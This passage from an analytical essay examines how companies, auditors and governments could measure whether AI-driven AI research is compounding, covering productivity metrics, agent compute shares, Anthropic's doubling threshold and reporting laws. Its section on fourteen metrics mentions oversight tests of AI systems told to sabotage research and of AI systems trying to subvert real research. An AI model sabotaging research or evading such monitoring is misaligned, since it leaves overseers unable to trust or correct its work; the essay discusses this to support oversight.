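| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising, but would take roughly a century |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly falling |
| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century |
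| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that such a "Singularity" was not near. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson counted four of the six predictions in an early version as having the wrong sign. Participants in the forum discussion objected that the tests used a fairly short stretch of data and relied on strong assumptions about how technology works. The data also predate today's AI. *Data-Driven Automation* gives another reason to be cautious about projecting the old results forward. In its model, machines may at first complement human labour and later become able to replace it, so a test that correctly found weak substitution in the past could miss the change.

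Even up-to-date versions of these tests would detect compounding late, because a sector affects national growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. Suppose a sector stays at 1% of output while its productivity grows by 20%, 30%, 45% and 67.5% in four successive years. Its productivity almost quadruples, but its annual contribution to national growth rises only from 0.2 to about 0.7 percentage points. American productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

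The sector's share might also shrink as its progress accelerates. If its prices fall in line with productivity and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers end up spending only about half as much on its output as they did at the start. The sector would then contribute even less to growth.

National accounts also have trouble measuring work that companies don't sell. Statisticians generally value in-house software and research at their production cost. If an AI company gets twice as much research from the same budget, its recorded investment doesn't change. The gain appears in the statistics only later, when the company sells a better product or its customers become more productive.

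## What companies and governments could track

Outsiders who rely on test scores may need about three years to tell a compounding loop from a one-time change in pace. AI companies could find out sooner, because their accounts and computer logs already record how many chips run experiments, how many run agents and how many people work on research. They would still have to choose figures that distinguish the two and are hard to manipulate.

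### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the share of AI research that AI does and the effects of this. Four of them concern only human oversight: how often a company catches an AI that testers have told to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misconduct, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. Some of these numbers would improve if a company checked less carefully, since reviewers who check less code find fewer defects.

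The other ten have more to do with the speed of research.

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Tasks leak into training data, and companies leave out weak results |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Whether people still add anything | The company picks tasks that suit AI, or less skilled people |
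| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | How fast AI is improving | Larger training runs can produce part of the gain |
| Staff surveys | Uplift by type of task | People misjudge their own speed, and questions can be leading |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI helps set the direction of research | Staff understate it to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Priorities change for other reasons |
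| Number and performance of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Hiring continues while people remain the bottleneck |
| Compute by type of use | Whether chips are moving to AI agents | Companies define the categories differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | A large training run raises it too |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much autonomy AI has | Human approval becomes a formality |

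Compute's share of spending is easy to calculate but can be misleading. If a company spends $100 million on research staff and $400 million on compute, the share is 80%. Adding a $500 million training run raises it to 90%, even though AI does no more of the research. Chan and colleagues suggest combining this metric with the breakdown of compute by use, which would show that the extra money went to training.

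Test scores have a different problem, because fewer tests remain difficult for models. Scores on individual tests can also be erratic. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model family, reports that the flagship model scored 57.9% on an internal index of progress towards recursive self-improvement, up from 41.7% for its predecessor. But on one test, based on NanoGPT, the flagship scored 9.7%, lower than the 14.5% scored by a cheaper model from the same family.

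Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened, and that a small change in a metric can accompany a large change in speed. Suppose AI does 95% of research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest. By Amdahl's law, research can be at most 20 times as fast as it was without AI. If the automated share then rises by only four percentage points, to 99%, the limit rises to 100 times.

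Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and they have reasons to misreport them. Chan and colleagues think a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company looking for investors might exaggerate it. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations check the figures or run the surveys, and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a company that has automated far more than the others. If agents use 10% of research compute at four companies and 60% at a fifth company of the same size, the industry average is 20%.

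### The data that would fill in the equation

Cunningham and colleagues ask for fewer measurements, chosen to fill the gaps in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies, how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes directly (for example, the share of technical advances it makes).

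The first two requests would provide enough data to calculate the return to research, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Growth in effort is the average growth of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on running agents. Over a year, its staff doubles, its experiments triple and its use of agents grows tenfold. The weighted average of the natural logarithms of these growth factors is 1.10, so research effort has tripled. If algorithms have also become three times as efficient, the return is 1.

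An analyst who left out the agents would calculate that effort had grown only 2.6-fold and that the return was 1.14. A company could therefore make its loop look stronger by leaving out a fast-growing input. It could also choose the benchmark on which efficiency had improved most. To check the efficiency figure, outsiders would need the training compute of individual models released since 2024. Kaplan's disclosure about the year's Claude models gives only an upper limit for most of them.

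The share of advances made by AI depends on how a company counts them. Suppose AI finds 15 improvements that each cut training compute by 1%, while people find five that each cut it by 20%. AI has made 75% of the advances but only about 12% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The company would need to weight each advance by its effect and decide who gets credit when a person suggests an idea and an agent makes it work.

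Even a perfect count would measure AI's contribution at only one point in time. If AI supplied half of all progress and people contributed as much as they would have without it, progress would be twice as fast. To learn whether the gain compounds, the company would have to repeat the count as its models improved.

### The share of compute that runs agents

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI. This share is useful to know because it helps determine how much research speeds up when models improve.

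If an extra dollar spent on agents produced more research than an extra dollar spent on experiments, a sensible company would move money to agents until an extra dollar produced the same amount of research in either use. At that point, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, which is the percentage increase in research effort from using 1% more of that input. A company that spends 10% of its research budget on agents would therefore get about 0.1% more research effort from running 1% more of them.

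How much a better model adds to research effort depends heavily on the share of the budget that goes to agents. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point improvement in ECI is worth 15 to 30% more copies of the old model. If agents take 10% of the budget, that improvement adds 1.5 to 3% to research effort. If they take half, it adds 7.5 to 15%, which is at best about enough for the loop to sustain itself. The estimate is shaky because it combines two older studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

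If nothing else changed, the 100-fold rise in six months that OpenAI reported in July would also make the contribution of better models about 100 times as large. But OpenAI published only the increase, not the share of compute itself, which must have started at 1% or less because it can't exceed 100% now. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would leave the loop very weak, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% could bring it close to the threshold. OpenAI would also have to include salaries to turn the share of compute into a share of spending.

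The figure reflects how valuable the company believes its agents are. A chip that runs an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so OpenAI's managers must have thought agents were becoming much more valuable. They could be mistaken, like the developers in METR's first trial who wrongly thought AI was speeding them up. The share might also fall as AI improved, if the same agents needed less compute to run. A company would also have to decide how to classify reinforcement learning, which trains a model by running it many times.

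OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure counts an hour of agent time the same whether the agent succeeds or fails, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly.

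The breakdown of agents' work by type may be the most informative measure. Agents did more of every type of research activity between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. If that fraction began to rise, it would suggest that agents were taking over work that now depends on people, which a rise in agent hours alone wouldn't show.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

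*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI report metrics such as productivity but have not proposed levels at which these metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of its models, does include a threshold for the overall pace of progress. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year, and Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026.

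According to Cotra's summary, the version that took effect in July sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up below this threshold. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found that the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

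In its review of the report, METR thought the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's evidence that the company had crossed it, whereas Anthropic had told investors only that it might cross it soon.

Such disagreement is hard to avoid when METR's main estimate, 1.9, is so close to the threshold of 2. If Anthropic had measured an earlier rate of 14.4 points a year instead of 15.5, its later rate of 28.8 would have been exactly double. The choice of baseline or benchmarks can determine whether the threshold is met.

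The threshold is also a poor test for compounding. For example, two companies' models might both start out gaining 15 points a year. At the first company, AI tools double the pace to 30 points a year, where it stays, so the company crosses the threshold even though its gains are not compounding. At the second, better tools raise the pace by 40% every year with no extra staff or chips. Its pace is 21 points a year after one year and 29.4 after two, so it stays below the threshold for just over two years while its gains compound. After four years, its pace is almost 58 points a year.

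The word "expect" could help, because the second company might anticipate the doubling. But a year of scores would be too little to establish the trend, so the company would need other evidence. The requirement about the cause is also a problem. If better AI earned a company more money and it used that money to buy more chips, those chips would be part of a compounding loop, yet the company could attribute the faster progress to computing power.

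A doubling threshold is still useful for managing risk, because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as much time to test safeguards at each level of ability, whatever the cause of the speedup. Checks against the threshold also have to be quick. METR published its review almost four months after July 15, and at twice the old pace, models would make almost eight months' worth of progress in that time.

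A one-time gain could also meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Chan and colleagues quote the threshold, which a model reaches when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

### What governments ask for and what the law requires

The AI Security Institute published its primer on November 30, 2026, partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public track automated AI research. The institute worries that progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. It also points out that the more of this research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. On that reasoning, governments need evidence about how companies use AI internally, as well as test results for the models they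 release, though the primer does not oblige companies to provide any of this.

The laws that Chan and colleagues discuss require little of this evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company can do that without reporting its uplift, spending shares or growth in algorithmic efficiency. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the systems it covers. That would help estimate algorithmic efficiency but would not show how a company divides its research budget among people, experiments and agents.

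OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A short reporting requirement could be useful. Suppose a company reports that it spends 20% of its research budget on agents, and that efficiency and research effort both tripled in a year, which makes the return to research 1. Suppose also that one ECI point is worth 25% more copies, and that each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds 6.5 points. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 6.5, or about 0.33, well below the threshold of 1.

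If the agents' share reached 50% a year later and nothing else changed, the loop's strength would be about 0.81. A regulator would see the loop approaching the threshold, possibly before the pace of progress had doubled. The estimate would be rough, because the formula assumes that the company spends its money efficiently and that past rates of progress have been fairly steady. A regulator should therefore pay more attention to large changes over time than to the exact value.

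### Ranking the measures

In the Jones model, a one-time gain raises the constant factor m, while compounding depends on the exponent φ. The table ranks the measures by how much we can learn from them about φ or, when AI does part of the research, about the equivalent measure of the loop's strength.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each generation of tools to build the next, with fixed staff and compute | Exponent | The company, with an outside auditor |
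| Rise in research output per ECI point, in repeated trials | Main unknown part of the exponent | The company, with an outside auditor |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency compared with growth of research inputs | Part of the exponent | The company; outsiders can make rough estimates |
| Agents' share of research spending | Part of the exponent | The company; governments through confidential reports |
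| Test scores over several years, adjusted for inputs | Exponent, but late | Anyone, for released models |
| Share of progress made by AI | Constant factor | The company |
| Current pace compared with an earlier pace | Constant factor, if AI is the cause | The company or an assessor with access |
| Trials with and without AI, and staff surveys | Constant factor | The company or outside researchers |
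| Agent hours, tokens and share of code written by AI | Neither | The company |
| Headcount, staff time and compute's share of spending | Neither | The company; outsiders can estimate headcount |
| AI's permissions and role in decisions | Neither | The company; governments through confidential reports |

Uplift trials become more informative, and can rank higher in the table, when a company repeats them with each new model. Repeating token counts does not make them more informative, because token use can grow without producing more research.

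The measures at the top need experiments or internal records that outsiders can't get without the company's cooperation. Even access may not be enough, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show. Governments could require companies to let an auditor check the underlying data and publish a few results, such as the change in build time from one generation of tools to the next. Those results would help competitors much less than the methods behind them would.
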